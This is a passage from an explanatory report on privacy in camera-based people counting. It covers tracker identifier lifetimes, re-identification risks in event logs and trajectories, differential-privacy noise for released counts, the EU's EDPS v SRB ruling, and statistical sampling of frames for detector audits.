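Newer work has similar results. Every leading tracker on the MOT17 and MOT20 rankings in Adžemović's survey uses a re-identification network, but he attributes little of their accuracy to it. SparseTrack, which instead sorts people by their apparent distance from the camera, scores 65.1 on MOT17, level with BoT-SORT's 65.0. On MOT20 it scores 63.5, while the best tracker, which combines embeddings with many other refinements, reaches 66.4. The 2.9-point difference is a reasonable upper estimate of the accuracy a crowded site would lose by tracking without appearance features.

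Borges, Garrote and Nunes (2026), in *Does Appearance Help?*, tested appearance embeddings in a tracker for mobile robots that detects pedestrians with a laser scanner. Combining appearance and position in one score made tracking worse. Embeddings helped when the tracker matched people by position first and used appearance only for those still unmatched. *Persistent Identity in Person Tracking* (2026) compared ordinary trackers with a system that enrols people in a gallery so that it can recognise them later. On nine videos, ByteTrack had a higher average IDF1 than either version of the gallery system.

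### Broken tracks at a counting line

None of these scores measures whether a shop's hourly total is right. That depends on where tracks break and on what the shop counts.

If one in ten of a shop's 5,000 visitors is hidden behind someone for a second and reappears with a new track identifier, counting identifiers would give 5,500 visitors. Counting line crossings would miss a visitor only if they crossed the line during the hidden second. If each visitor is in view for 8 seconds, the chance of that is about one in eight, so the count would miss about 60 people, or 1.2%. Keeping lost tracks for two seconds would recover many of them, because the old track would resume on the other side of the line and the crossing would be counted.

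The real figure could be higher, because people bunch together in doorways. Placing the counting line a metre or two inside the shop helps, as does pointing the camera straight down, because people block each other from view less at that angle.

Line counting can count a person standing on the line more than once, because their bounding box wobbles across it. The usual remedy is to draw two lines and count a track only after it has crossed both, at most once in each direction. Two people passing in the doorway can also swap identifiers. If a track follows a woman up to the line as she enters and then follows a man back out, the counter misses one entry and one exit, although the number of people inside stays correct.

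Wojke and colleagues noticed that most of DeepSORT's false detections came from fixed scenery, such as a signpost the detector mistook for a person. These detections formed stationary tracks, which don't cross the counting line and so don't add to the count.

Appearance embeddings don't stop a tracker from giving people new identifiers after long absences unless it also keeps lost tracks for a long time. *Persistent Identity in Person Tracking* interrupted videos with title cards lasting 60 frames. SORT, ByteTrack and BoT-SORT all gave people new identifiers afterwards, because none of them keeps a lost track for more than 30 frames. This limit is desirable in a people counter because it helps avoid persistent identifiers.

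### How long an identifier should last

What a shop can learn about its visitors depends mostly on how long it can recognise the same person. The shop has four main options.

| Question | No identifier | Random number per track | Value that changes daily | Lasting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people are in view? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many came in? | Rough estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
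| How many are in the shop? | Only if cameras cover all of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How long did people stand at a display? | No | Yes, if it is in one camera's view | Yes | Yes |
| How many different people came today? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which routes did they take between cameras? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| How many came back another day? | No | No | No | Yes |

The system counts the boxes in each frame and then discards them, without assigning identifiers. This is enough to report the length of a queue or raise an alert when a room is too full.

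The tracker needs a number for each person while they are in view, but the number can be random, held only in memory and deleted afterwards. The record that somebody came in at 10:42:09 doesn't need to include the number. Entries minus exits gives the number of people in the shop, though errors accumulate. If there are 2,500 entries in a day and the counter misses 1% of them but no exits, the total will be 25 too low by closing time, so the shop should reset it to zero each night.

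These counts also give the average length of a visit without following anyone through the shop. In a steady period, the average number of people inside equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay. With 412 entries an hour and an average of 103 people inside, the average visit lasts 15 minutes. The calculation doesn't show how much visits vary around that average.

Web analytics services often replace a visitor's IP address with a hash that includes a salt, a secret random value, and change the salt each day. The same visitor then gets the same code all day and a different one the next day. This works for a number plate, which is the same string every time, but not for a person's appearance, because embeddings of the same person vary between images and hashing them removes the similarity that software needs to match them.

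A shop's camera system that assigns each person a daily identifier has to store everyone's embeddings until closing time and match each new arrival against them. Until the shop deletes the embeddings, it can link people as easily as it could with a persistent identifier. For number plates hashed with a daily salt, the shop also has to destroy the old salts, since anyone who keeps them can recompute the hashes and link a plate across days.

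Counting different people this way is also less accurate than it sounds. At one false match per 10,000 comparisons, the looser end of the usual target for face recognition, the last of 5,000 visitors has a 39% chance of being matched to a stranger. Over the whole day, the system would mistake about 21% of new visitors for people it had already seen. A stricter threshold reduces these errors but fails to recognize more of the people who do return.

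Keeping a lasting value for each customer is the only option that shows how many come back next week, but it also creates an archive in which a regular's 30 visits form a single record. A shop could instead ask 400 customers at the till whether they also came last week. The resulting percentage would be accurate to within about five points, assuming that those customers are typical and remember correctly.

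### Trackers that compute embeddings and throw them away

Some shops will buy a tracker that uses embeddings internally but reports only counts. If it deletes each track's embeddings when the track ends, it exposes little more than a motion-only tracker. A buyer cannot tell from a tracker's name whether it uses embeddings, because ByteTrack and BoT-SORT can both run with or without them. The simplest proof that a tracker does not use them is that the device contains no re-identification network, but Adžemović describes another family of trackers, including FairMOT, in which a single network produces both the boxes and the embeddings. For those trackers, the buyer has to check what happens to the network's output.

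The length of the tracker's memory is often a setting. DeepSORT was tested with a limit of 30 frames. At the shop's frame rate, a limit of 1,296,000 would keep every lost track for a day, and the embeddings of all 5,000 visitors would take up only about 256 megabytes. The position check probably wouldn't prevent matches hours later, because the filter's estimate of where a lost person is becomes so uncertain that almost any position is plausible. Changing this one number would turn the tracker into a re-identification system. The same change would have much less effect in BoT-SORT, which ignores embeddings unless the boxes overlap.

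Exported tracks and debug logs need checking too, since developers may save embeddings that nobody needs, as happened at Cadillac Fairview.

### REVAMP²T and following people without faces

*REVAMP²T* (Neff, Mendieta and colleagues, 2019), a system from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, is designed to track pedestrians across many cameras without storing images of them. An edge device beside each camera detects people by their body joints, converts the cropped image of each person into an embedding of 1,280 numbers, and predicts where they will be over the next five frames. The system uses the embeddings to recognise the same person on other cameras.

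Neff and colleagues wanted to protect people from network eavesdroppers, staff with access to the system and anyone who steals a device. The device destroys each image after analysis and never writes it to permanent storage. The system uses no face recognition and keeps no standing database of people. It creates an identity when someone first comes into view and deletes it once no camera is tracking them. Neff and colleagues argue that this lets the system tell people apart without identifying them.

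REVAMP²T tracks people fairly well. On video from eight cameras on a university campus, it scored an IDF1 of 74.8%, compared with 79.1% for DeepCC, a leading system that analyses recorded video and can use both earlier and later frames. REVAMP²T used about a sixth of the power of DeepCC on a single graphics card. A railway station that needs to know how crowds move between platforms would expose far less about its passengers with this design than with a month of stored video.

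Tracking without appearance features still follows individuals. Across several cameras, a higher IDF1 score means that the system links more of each person's movements, so a more accurate system is also more intrusive. A guard who sees a woman in a yellow raincoat at one camera could look up her track number and see where else she has been, without learning her name. That could count as identifying her under the EDPB's draft definition, which doesn't require a name.

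Anyone who can run the network on a photograph of somebody can look for a match among the embeddings, and Neff and colleagues have published the project's code. They therefore go too far in saying that the embeddings have "zero meaning outside the constraints of our system" and reveal nothing about a person's identity. Deleting the embeddings quickly does limit the damage, because an intruder could search only for people the system is tracking at the time.

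*Understanding Ethics, Privacy, and Regulations in Smart Video Surveillance for Public Safety* (Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system from the same laboratory that keeps more data. It uses ByteTrack within each camera and gives each person a global identifier across all of them. It stores no images, but its database records every global identifier with the camera, the time, the person's actions and a score for how abnormal their behaviour looks. The system retrains its re-identification network, usually within minutes, and destroys the old version. Much like changing a salt, this prevents new embeddings from matching old ones, but it doesn't remove links already saved under a global identifier.

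The application shows users how busy each place is now, which requires no identifiers. It also shows the total number of people across all cameras, using the global identifier to avoid counting one person several times. Counting people at the entrances would give much the same total at any site where people must enter through a door.

*Privacy conscious computer vision*, a Finnish master's thesis (Yrjänäinen, 2020), describes a design for a museum in which small computers beside the cameras send embeddings instead of images to a cloud server. The server groups the embeddings to estimate how many people came, and it can also link a visitor across cameras and times. The museum could measure attendance by counting people as they cross a line at each door, and would need the embeddings only to find out which rooms the same person visited.

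## What records without identifiers still reveal, and how counts are released

A counter that tracks people by position and deletes its track identifiers still leaves event records, such as "one person, entrance, inward, 10:42:09". That record doesn't identify anyone on its own, but someone with a second set of records can often work out which events belong to the same person.

### Matching records by time

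Suppose the example shop opens for 14 hours a day, so its 5,000 daily visitors arrive at an average of 357 an hour, or one every ten seconds. A second camera watches the pharmacy counter at the back, which is a 27 to 33 second walk from the door. Both cameras store exact times and no identifiers. Someone can estimate when a pharmacy customer entered by checking the door's records from 27 to 33 seconds earlier. On average, that six-second window contains 0.6 other people. If people arrive independently, it contains nobody else 55% of the time. In a quiet hour with 60 entries, that rises to about 90%.

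The second set of records can also come from outside the camera system, for example from a car park barrier or a phone's location history. Network traffic can supply it too. If a device sends one message per entry, anyone watching the network can see when each entry happened, even if the messages are encrypted. Zou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which eavesdroppers worked out people's daily activities from the bursts in an encrypted video stream. Sending one batch an hour hides the time of each entry.

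### Searching by description

Some systems store text about what the camera saw. The Graz prototype's language model never receives a picture, so its sentence about "one individual" could describe anyone. A vision-language model that looks at the frame might write "man in a red coat with a pushchair stops at the window". If one visitor in 50 wears a red coat, one in 40 has a pushchair and the two are unrelated, one visitor in 2,000 has both. That is two or three people a day, so anyone who saw the man that morning can find his record.

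Research on text-based person search shows roughly how much such a sentence reveals. A network receives a written description and ranks a gallery of pictures by how well they fit it. *ROGLE* (2026) reports that the top-ranked picture showed the right person 76.9% of the time (Rank-1 accuracy) on CUHK-PEDES, the most widely used test. According to *Text-based Aerial-Ground Person Retrieval* (2025), this test has 6,156 descriptions and 3,074 pictures of 1,000 people, so a random guess would be right about once in a thousand tries. ROGLE scored 67.0% on ICFG-PEDES, which has a gallery of 19,848 pictures, and 65.2% on RSTPReid, which represents real surveillance footage.

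Other recent systems do about as well on CUHK-PEDES. *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026) describes a method that improved a 76.9% baseline by one point. *FitPro* (2025) reports 78.4%, and above 92% in an interactive version of the test, where the search continues over several rounds.

Annotators wrote the test descriptions while looking at the pictures, so the descriptions are more like a vision-language model's output than a witness's memory. The shop has five times as many visitors a day as the test has people, which makes matching harder, but someone with the shop's text log and a neighbouring shop's video from the same day could still match many of the logged descriptions to faces.

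A description of a coat usually links records for only a day, but "woman with a guide dog" may describe the same customer every week. In a small town, that written description is a persistent identifier. Zou and colleagues make a similar point about always-on cameras such as smart glasses, where harmless details like a person's routine become sensitive as they accumulate.

### Paths through several cameras

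A system that follows people between cameras can delete every name and number from its database and still keep each person's path, a list of places and times that few people share in full. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which located each person by the nearest antenna and the hour. Four randomly chosen points from a person's path were enough to single out 95% of people. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, which analysed phone data from Shenzhen, found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that the share levelled off near 80% with more points. A larger population reduces the risk only a little, as the title of a later study, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, suggests.

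A shop has fewer people, but the recorded times are more precise. Suppose ten cameras record the minute at which each person passes, and the average visitor passes five of them. The day's 25,000 sightings are spread over 8,400 combinations of camera and minute, or about three for each. Someone who knows that a person was by the shoes at 10:50 can narrow the records to a handful of candidates, and a second sighting ten minutes later will usually narrow them to one person or one family.

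An attacker may find those points in a photograph. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts how poor anonymisation exposed the cab numbers in New York taxi records. Paparazzi pictures often show the number of the cab a celebrity is in, so anyone could look up the journey. A path alone can also identify someone. The EDPB gives the example of app data in which one person spends every night in the same residential building and every working day in the same office. Paths through an office building that start at the same desk each morning would be just as revealing.

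### Recovering paths from counts

Replacing paths with totals removes the list of places for each person, but in some conditions a program can rebuild it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, tested this on phone data from a large Chinese city. One dataset covered 15,500 users of an app for two weeks, and the other covered 100,000 customers of a phone company for one week. The researchers reduced both to the number of people at each phone tower in each half-hour, and then tried to recover the individual paths in three steps:

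1. At night, the program assumes that people stay where they are.
2. During the day, it assumes that each person keeps moving at their last speed and in the same direction. It pairs these predictions with the places in the next set of counts, using the same Hungarian algorithm that trackers use to pair boxes.
3. It joins one day's paths to the next day's by matching those that visit the same towers about equally often.

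The recovered paths showed the correct tower for 91% of half-hour periods for the app's users and 73% for the phone company's customers. More than 95% of the recovered paths could be uniquely identified by their two most frequent places, which are probably home and work for most people.

These figures need some discounting. The app's users spent 76% of their time at their most visited tower, so guessing that they never left it would be 76% accurate. The company's customers spent only 36% of their time at theirs, which makes the 73% more impressive. But when the researchers varied the number of people, they reported about 50% accuracy for 100,000 users, the full size of that dataset, and did not explain the difference.

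D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the attack in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* because the original data was private and the original paper lacked details of the program. On public data from about 40 people in Beijing, the original method reached at most 41% and their improved version 54%. On 197 taxis in Porto, the improved version reached at most 32%. They concluded that the leak was real but the first results were "over-exaggerated". Their test was also imperfect, since they had to fill gaps in the data and shift people's records onto the same dates.

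The attack works only if every count covers the same people. Hourly entry totals at a shop door are safe from this method because the visitors keep changing. An office that publishes the number of people in each room every ten minutes comes much closer to meeting the condition, because the same staff return each day and sit in the same places.

### Coarser records and fewer attributes

The simplest remedy is to store less precise times. With 357 arrivals an hour, about six people share an entry time rounded to the minute, and all 357 share one rounded to the hour. This protects people well when there is only one camera, because the record contains little besides the time.

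Paths are harder to blur. When Xu and colleagues merged phone towers into districts of about 100 towers each, the share of recovered paths that could be singled out from two places fell from 95% to 62%. Lengthening the time slots from 30 minutes to three hours instead raised the share from 95% to 98%. A person's places are more distinctive than their timetable, so a system that stores paths gains more from merging cameras into large zones than from rounding the times. Even then, each person's path is still a separate record. *YJMob100K*, a public dataset of 100,000 phone users in Japan, gives positions as 500-metre squares and half-hour slots with the dates hidden. For a camera system, a 500-metre square might cover a whole shopping centre.

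The next step is to drop attributes that the task doesn't require. A shop deciding whether it needs a wider lift can count pushchairs without recording the colour of anyone's coat. A vision-language model can choose from a fixed list of events, such as "fall" or "blocked exit", instead of writing a sentence.

Attributes also create a privacy risk in totals, because each one splits visitors into smaller groups. The software in Cadillac Fairview's malls sorted faces into eight age groups and two genders. With those categories, hourly counts over 14 hours would divide the shop's 5,000 visitors into 224 groups averaging 22 people. Quarter-hourly counts would reduce the average to between five and six, and the groups for the oldest visitors late in the evening may well contain one person.

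### Small counts and subtraction

Many organisations suppress small counts, withholding any total below a threshold such as ten. Anyone who knows the person behind a total of one can tell what that person did. A zero can be just as informative. If a manager knows that eight stockroom staff were due by nine and the staff door count shows no entries before then, the manager can tell that all eight were late.

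Suppression can fail when an organisation releases several totals about the same people. Suppose the shop publishes four figures for one hour:

| | All visitors | Visitors without a pushchair |
|---|---|---|
| Came in | 412 | 411 |
| Stopped at the pharmacy counter | 38 | 37 |

Every number in the table is far above ten, but subtracting along the top row shows that one visitor had a pushchair. Subtracting along the bottom row shows that this visitor went to the pharmacy counter. A neighbour who saw a man set off with a pushchair could then infer that he went there. The shop would have suppressed the count of one pushchair at the pharmacy if someone had requested it directly.

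In an EDPB example, one report gives the total pay of a company's engineers as €550,000. Another shows that there are six engineers and that five of them are in a team paid €480,000 in total, so the sixth earns €70,000.

The shop could also withhold one of the larger totals so that the subtraction no longer works. It would then have to check each new figure against everything it had already released, including figures another department sent to the landlord. This is easy with a few hourly totals, but close to impossible if staff can ask a dashboard for any combination of time, zone and age group.

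### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy avoids checking old releases by adding random noise to every figure. It is a mathematical condition on the program that produces the figures. Take two databases, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one person's data is missing from one of them. A randomised program $\mathcal{A}$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

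$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S]$$

The privacy parameter $\epsilon$ limits how much one person's presence can change the chance of any result. With $\epsilon = 1$, that chance can change by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular woman visited, the published figures can raise that estimate to at most 73%. This limit holds whatever else they know, including the movements of every other customer.

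The usual way to meet the condition for counts is the Laplace mechanism. It adds to each count a random number $x$ with probability density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|x|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}$$

The sensitivity $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the released counts, adding up the sizes of the changes. Moving a count by one changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{1/b}$, so one person can change the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/b} = e^{\epsilon}$.

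Suppose the shop releases 14 hourly entry counts of about 357 each and assumes that nobody comes in more than twice a day. Then $\Delta = 2$, and with $\epsilon = 1$ the noise has scale $b = 2$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2} \times 2$, or about 2.8, which is 0.8% of an average hourly count. The published count is within six of the true one 95% of the time. The errors partly cancel when the hours are added, so the noise in the day's total of about 5,000 has a standard deviation of about 11. The camera's counting errors will usually be larger than this noise.

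Quarter-hourly counts would not need more noise per count, because a person who comes in twice still adds only two to the total across the list. The same noise would be a larger share of each count, though, at about 3% of an average count of 89. In an hour with one visitor, the noise hides that visitor. The shop can round the noisy counts and replace negative ones with zero without weakening the privacy guarantee, provided it doesn't look at the true counts again.

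The noise also keeps the subtraction from revealing a single pushchair. One visit can add one to each of the four pushchair and pharmacy totals, so two visits can change them by a combined eight, and the noise needs a scale of 8. The noise in the difference between two totals then has a standard deviation of 16, much larger than the change of one that a single pushchair makes. If a shop set the noise for each total without accounting for the others, its privacy guarantee would be weaker than it thought.

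The limit of two entries per person per day is an assumption that the camera cannot enforce, because recognising a third visit would require the persistent identifier that the shop chose not to have. A courier who comes in 20 times gets a weaker guarantee, $\epsilon = 10$ instead of 1, and staff who go out for breaks also exceed the limit. One visitor can also hide another from the detector, so a person's presence may change the count by more than their own entries.

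The guarantee weakens over time because the $\epsilon$ values of successive releases add up. If the shop publishes new counts every day at $\epsilon = 1$, any single day keeps that protection, but a month's figures together protect a daily customer only at $\epsilon = 30$, where the factor is about ten trillion and the bound is too loose to be useful. Averaging the counts also reduces the noise. The average noise in the ten o'clock count has a standard deviation of only 0.5 over 30 days, and 0.15 over a year. A customer who comes in at ten every day adds one to the average, so somebody who knew the rest of the crowd exactly could detect her. In practice nobody does, and ordinary variation in trade hides her too, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee this extra protection.

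To keep the whole month at $\epsilon = 1$, the shop would have to use $\epsilon = 1/30$ each day. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 85, or 24% of an average hour's count. Looser versions of differential privacy allow somewhat less noise. The shop could also publish less often, or accept a guarantee that covers each day separately and say so plainly.

Noise protects only the counts the shop releases. The exact counts stay on the shop's computer until the shop deletes them, and a fire alarm that depends on the number of people inside should keep using the exact count.

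### Privid and untrusted analysis code

The Laplace mechanism needs a reliable value for $\Delta$, which is easy to find for a simple sum. It is much harder to find for a neural network that somebody else wrote, because one person's appearance could change the network's output in any way. *Privid* (2021), by Frank Cangialosi of MIT and colleagues at several universities, describes a system for this case. A video owner, such as a city, lets outside analysts run their own programs on its recordings. The analysts receive only noisy totals and never see the video.

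Cangialosi and colleagues protect anything that is visible for a short enough time, whereas earlier systems tried to find and hide every person in the video. The owner sets a duration $\rho$ and a number of appearances $K$, and the privacy guarantee covers everyone the camera sees at most $K$ times for at most $\rho$ seconds each time. It also covers their bags and gait, and the system doesn't have to detect the people or these details. Software estimates durations much better than it finds people. In one street video, the detector missed 76% of the objects, but the tracker still estimated the longest stay at 354 seconds. The true figure was 270, so a $\rho$ based on the estimate would have been long enough.

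Privid limits the effect of an analyst's code by controlling what the code can see. It cuts the video into short chunks and runs a fresh copy of the program on each, isolated from the others. Each copy must answer within a fixed time and may report only a limited number of results, with their values cut to a declared range. If a chunk lasts $c$ seconds, one appearance can touch at most

$$1 + \left\lceil \frac{\rho}{c} \right\rceil$$

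chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. Multiplying by $K$ and by the most that one chunk can add to the total gives the sensitivity.

MIT News' *Security tool guarantees privacy in surveillance footage* describes two analysts who both say they are counting pedestrians. One is, but the other's program looks for a man called Charlie and reports a large number whenever he appears. Privid has no way to distinguish the programs and adds the same noise to both results. The noise barely affects a total built from hundreds of people, but it hides the few video chunks that contain Charlie.

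However, the count needs much more noise if the shop doesn't trust whoever produces it. Suppose the shop let an outside firm count its visitors with one-minute chunks, a limit of 60 seconds and two appearances, and at most 20 people per chunk. One visitor could change the counts in four chunks by 20 each, so the sensitivity is 80, forty times that of the shop's own counter. With $\epsilon = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 113, which is 2% of a day's total but 32% of an average hour's.

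Cangialosi and colleagues tested Privid on three 12-hour public video streams and on a year of taxi records from Porto, which they treated as sightings by 105 imaginary cameras. They used $\epsilon = 1$ and ran each query 1,000 times. Their main result is an accuracy of 79% to 99% compared with the same analysis without Privid, but accuracy depends heavily on the question.

| Question | Period | Accuracy (%) |
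|---|---|---|
| How many people walked towards the campus? | 12 hours | 79.1 |
| How long do taxi drivers work on average? | 1 year | 94.1 |
| What share of the trees have leaves? | 12 hours | 98.2 to 99.9 |
| How long does the traffic light stay red? | 12 hours | 100 |

Counting people, the question most like the shop's, gave the lowest accuracy, on a true total of only 576. The traffic light question had perfect accuracy because the researchers masked everything else in the picture, so there was nobody to protect. Fixed masks over places where people linger, such as a bench, also cut the longest visible stay in the three streams by a factor of 1.7 to 9.7, and the noise falls roughly in proportion. The accuracy figures compare Privid with the unprotected software, which itself missed many people, rather than with the true number.

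Privid's protection also weakens when a person appears repeatedly. It gives each frame a privacy budget and rejects queries once earlier ones have used it up. This limits what analysts can learn by querying the same footage repeatedly, but it cannot limit how often someone walks past. If the policy allows two appearances, a person who appears twice a day gets a guarantee of $\epsilon$ for any one day, but only $7\epsilon$, a weaker guarantee, for whether they appeared at all that week.

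The larger drawback for a shop is that Privid protects people from the analysts but assumes that the owner is honest and keeps the video secure. Answering new questions about last month requires keeping last month's recordings, which thieves, insiders or courts could get access to. The owner could instead run a fixed question on live video and delete each chunk once it is processed, but a shop with one fixed question and its own counter has little need for Privid. Privid suits a city that already keeps its video and gets requests from many outsiders.

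Five years later, Zou and colleagues still count differential privacy among the methods that lose too much usefulness when applied to video. That judgement is fair when noise is added to each picture or when a system has to learn about one person, but it is too harsh for hourly totals in the hundreds, where the noise adds an error of under 1%.

### When an output stops being personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters when a camera's output becomes anonymous, and for whom. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 4 September 2025 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular while deciding whether to compensate them. It passed some of the comments to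 the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the SRB could connect to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, objected that the SRB had not told people it would share their comments with Deloitte.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union found that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, but that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who lacks the key. The court also held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data, so the duty of the Single Resolution Board (SRB) did not depend on what the recipient could do with the data later. The court set aside a lower court's decision in the SRB's favour and sent the case back (*Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

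The same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. Entry times recorded to the second are probably personal data for a shop that can match them to loyalty cards at the till. A university that receives the file without any till records may be unable to identify anyone, but the shop would still have to tell customers that the university receives the data.

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 accept this approach but rule out several ways of abusing it. A firm that analyses data on the shop's behalf is treated as being in the shop's position, so the shop can't make its records anonymous by outsourcing them. If the recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who could identify people, the data counts as personal for that transfer. A contract that forbids identification is a useful addition but doesn't count as a legal prohibition. The chance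 of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero, and the EDPB recommends rechecking it periodically as techniques improve.

The draft also applies to totals, which can relate to one person if a technique such as subtraction exposes that person. A dataset is anonymous only if everybody in it is protected. A month's table of hourly counts could therefore fail to be anonymous because of one row, such as the 5 a.m. row if only a cleaner is in the shop then, unless the shop removes that row or handles it separately. The shop still needs a lawful basis for using the camera, but anonymising the data immediately and deleting the original helps it argue that its interests outweigh the intrusion.

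The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would change the definition of personal data to follow the SRB ruling. The EDPB and the EDPS expressed "marked unease" about this in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, according to the National Law Review. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Their position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament also has a say, and *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments from its members.

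Hourly totals in the hundreds should be anonymous under either wording, so the dispute mainly affects vendors that receive event records or embeddings without names and want to treat them as anonymous.

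## Keeping a small sample of images for audit

Rounding and noise do not correct a wrong count, and a shop that deletes every frame has no images to check the count against. The shop also cannot show that the detector works after dark, or that it finds children and wheelchair users as reliably as everyone else.

Operators often want to delete images but also keep some as evidence. In *Report on assessment of challenges and opportunities*, Kamali, Gylling and colleagues (2024) describe how Statistics Sweden reused the ONS's traffic-camera software, mostly on cameras in Stockholm. They consider it a strength that the system stores no personal identifiers. But they also want persistent storage and regular backups of the images, because one of the source websites seemed to keep no copies. They add that nobody tested the model in heavy snow or stress-tested it in darkness during the project, which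 matters given Sweden's winters.

The usual compromise is an audit sample, a small set of images that the operator keeps temporarily so that people can compare them with the software's output.

### Choosing and labelling the frames

For the shop, the procedure could run like this:

1. Before the month starts, a random number generator picks 400 moments, with every frame equally likely.
2. At each of those moments, the device saves the raw frame together with the detector's output. It encrypts both and sends them to a separate store. The decryption key is not on the device, so a thief who takes the camera can't open the sample.
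3. A person draws a box around everyone visible in each frame, without seeing the detector's boxes, and adds any notes the audit needs, such as "child" or "pushchair".
4. Software compares the two sets of boxes and counts the people the detector missed and the boxes it drew around nothing.
5. The shop keeps the labels and the tallies, and deletes the images.

If the moments are picked in advance, nobody can choose frames that make the software look better than it is. The sample also includes frames in which the detector found nobody, which are needed to check for people it missed completely.

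Hiding the detector's boxes from the labeller matters for a similar reason. A labeller who only corrects the software's suggestions will tend to miss the same people it missed, which was a weakness of Yang and Hostens' test on barn video. Replacing the labeller with a second network has the same drawback. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained on machine-made labels mostly scored better than those trained on human ones, but the machine-made labels left out heavily hidden pedestrians that the labelling network had not detected. Such omissions may be tolerable in training data, but an audit needs to find the people the detector missed.

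After the shop deletes the images in step 5, it can't run next year's detector on them. It can partly make up for this by running any version it is considering on the images before deleting them. The shop also has to change its notice at the door, since it can no longer claim that it stores no images.

### What 400 frames can show

The camera produces about 38.9 million frames in 30 days. With an average of 0.46 people in each, 400 random frames contain about 185 images of people, almost all from different visits. A full archive would contain about 120 images from each of 150,000 person-visits, while the sample contains images from roughly one visit in 800, usually one image per visit.

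Random selection also makes the sample almost useless for linking visits. A customer who comes in every day appears in 3,600 frames a month but has only about a 3.6% chance of being in the sample, and less than a 0.1% chance of being in it twice.

The main thing the sample measures is recall, the share of the people really present that the detector found. If the detector found a share $\hat{p}$ of the $n$ people in the sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately

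$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With a measured recall of 90% on 185 people, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points, so the true recall is probably between 86% and 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

| Frames kept in a month | Images of people | 95% margin at 90% recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 14 |
| 400 | 185 | 4.3 |
| 1,900 | 880 | 2.0 |
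| 7,500 | 3,470 | 1.0 |

The formula assumes that each person is a separate test of the detector, but people in the same frame aren't independent, because they may stand in the same glare or hide one another. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the typical number of people in a frame and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If shoppers usually appear in pairs and $\rho$ is 0.3, the 185 people carry as much information as 142 independent ones, and the margin grows to 4.9 points. On a crowded station concourse, two frames with 120 people in each would give 240 images, but at the same correlation they would carry only as much information as about seven independent people.

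Spreading the frames over the month matters as much as their number. If the shop kept 400 consecutive frames instead, it would have 27 seconds of video showing perhaps four customers, each in about 80 frames.

Single frames can test the detector but not the count. A detector recall of 90% doesn't mean the count is 10% short, because the tracker can follow a visitor whom the detector misses in a few frames. Only a sequence of frames shows whether the software registered someone crossing the line. Thirty one-minute clips from opening hours would include about 180 visits, but they would also contain more than 20,000 images of people and show how each person walks. Counting visitors at the door without a camera is usually a better way to test the total.

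### Darkness, children and other small groups

Suppose 40 of the 400 frames come from the dark part of the evening and show about 18 people. At 90% recall, the simple formula gives a margin of 14 points, or a range of 76% to 104%. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the formula is unreliable here. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from about 69% to 97%, so the sample is too small to distinguish an excellent night-time detector from a poor one.

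The simple formula is even worse when the sample contains no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The rule of three is a better guide. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Zero errors in $n$ cases is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about $3/n$. If the detector found all 12 wheelchair users in the sample, it could still be missing nearly a quarter of wheelchair users overall.

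Stratified sampling puts more of the frames where the doubt is. The shop divides the month into periods, draws a fixed number of random frames from each, and combines the results:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $\hat{p}_h$ is the recall in period $h$ and $W_h$ is that period's share of all the people who appear. In the random sample, about 167 of the 400 frames came from the ten hours a day when the shop is shut. These frames add little, since almost any entry recorded at 3 a.m. is an error that the shop can spot without a picture. If the shop instead takes 200 frames from dark evenings and 200 from daytime opening hours, the margin for the evenings falls from 14 points to 6, and the overall margin is still about 4. However, this increases privacy exposure, because the sample contains about 265 images of people instead of 185.

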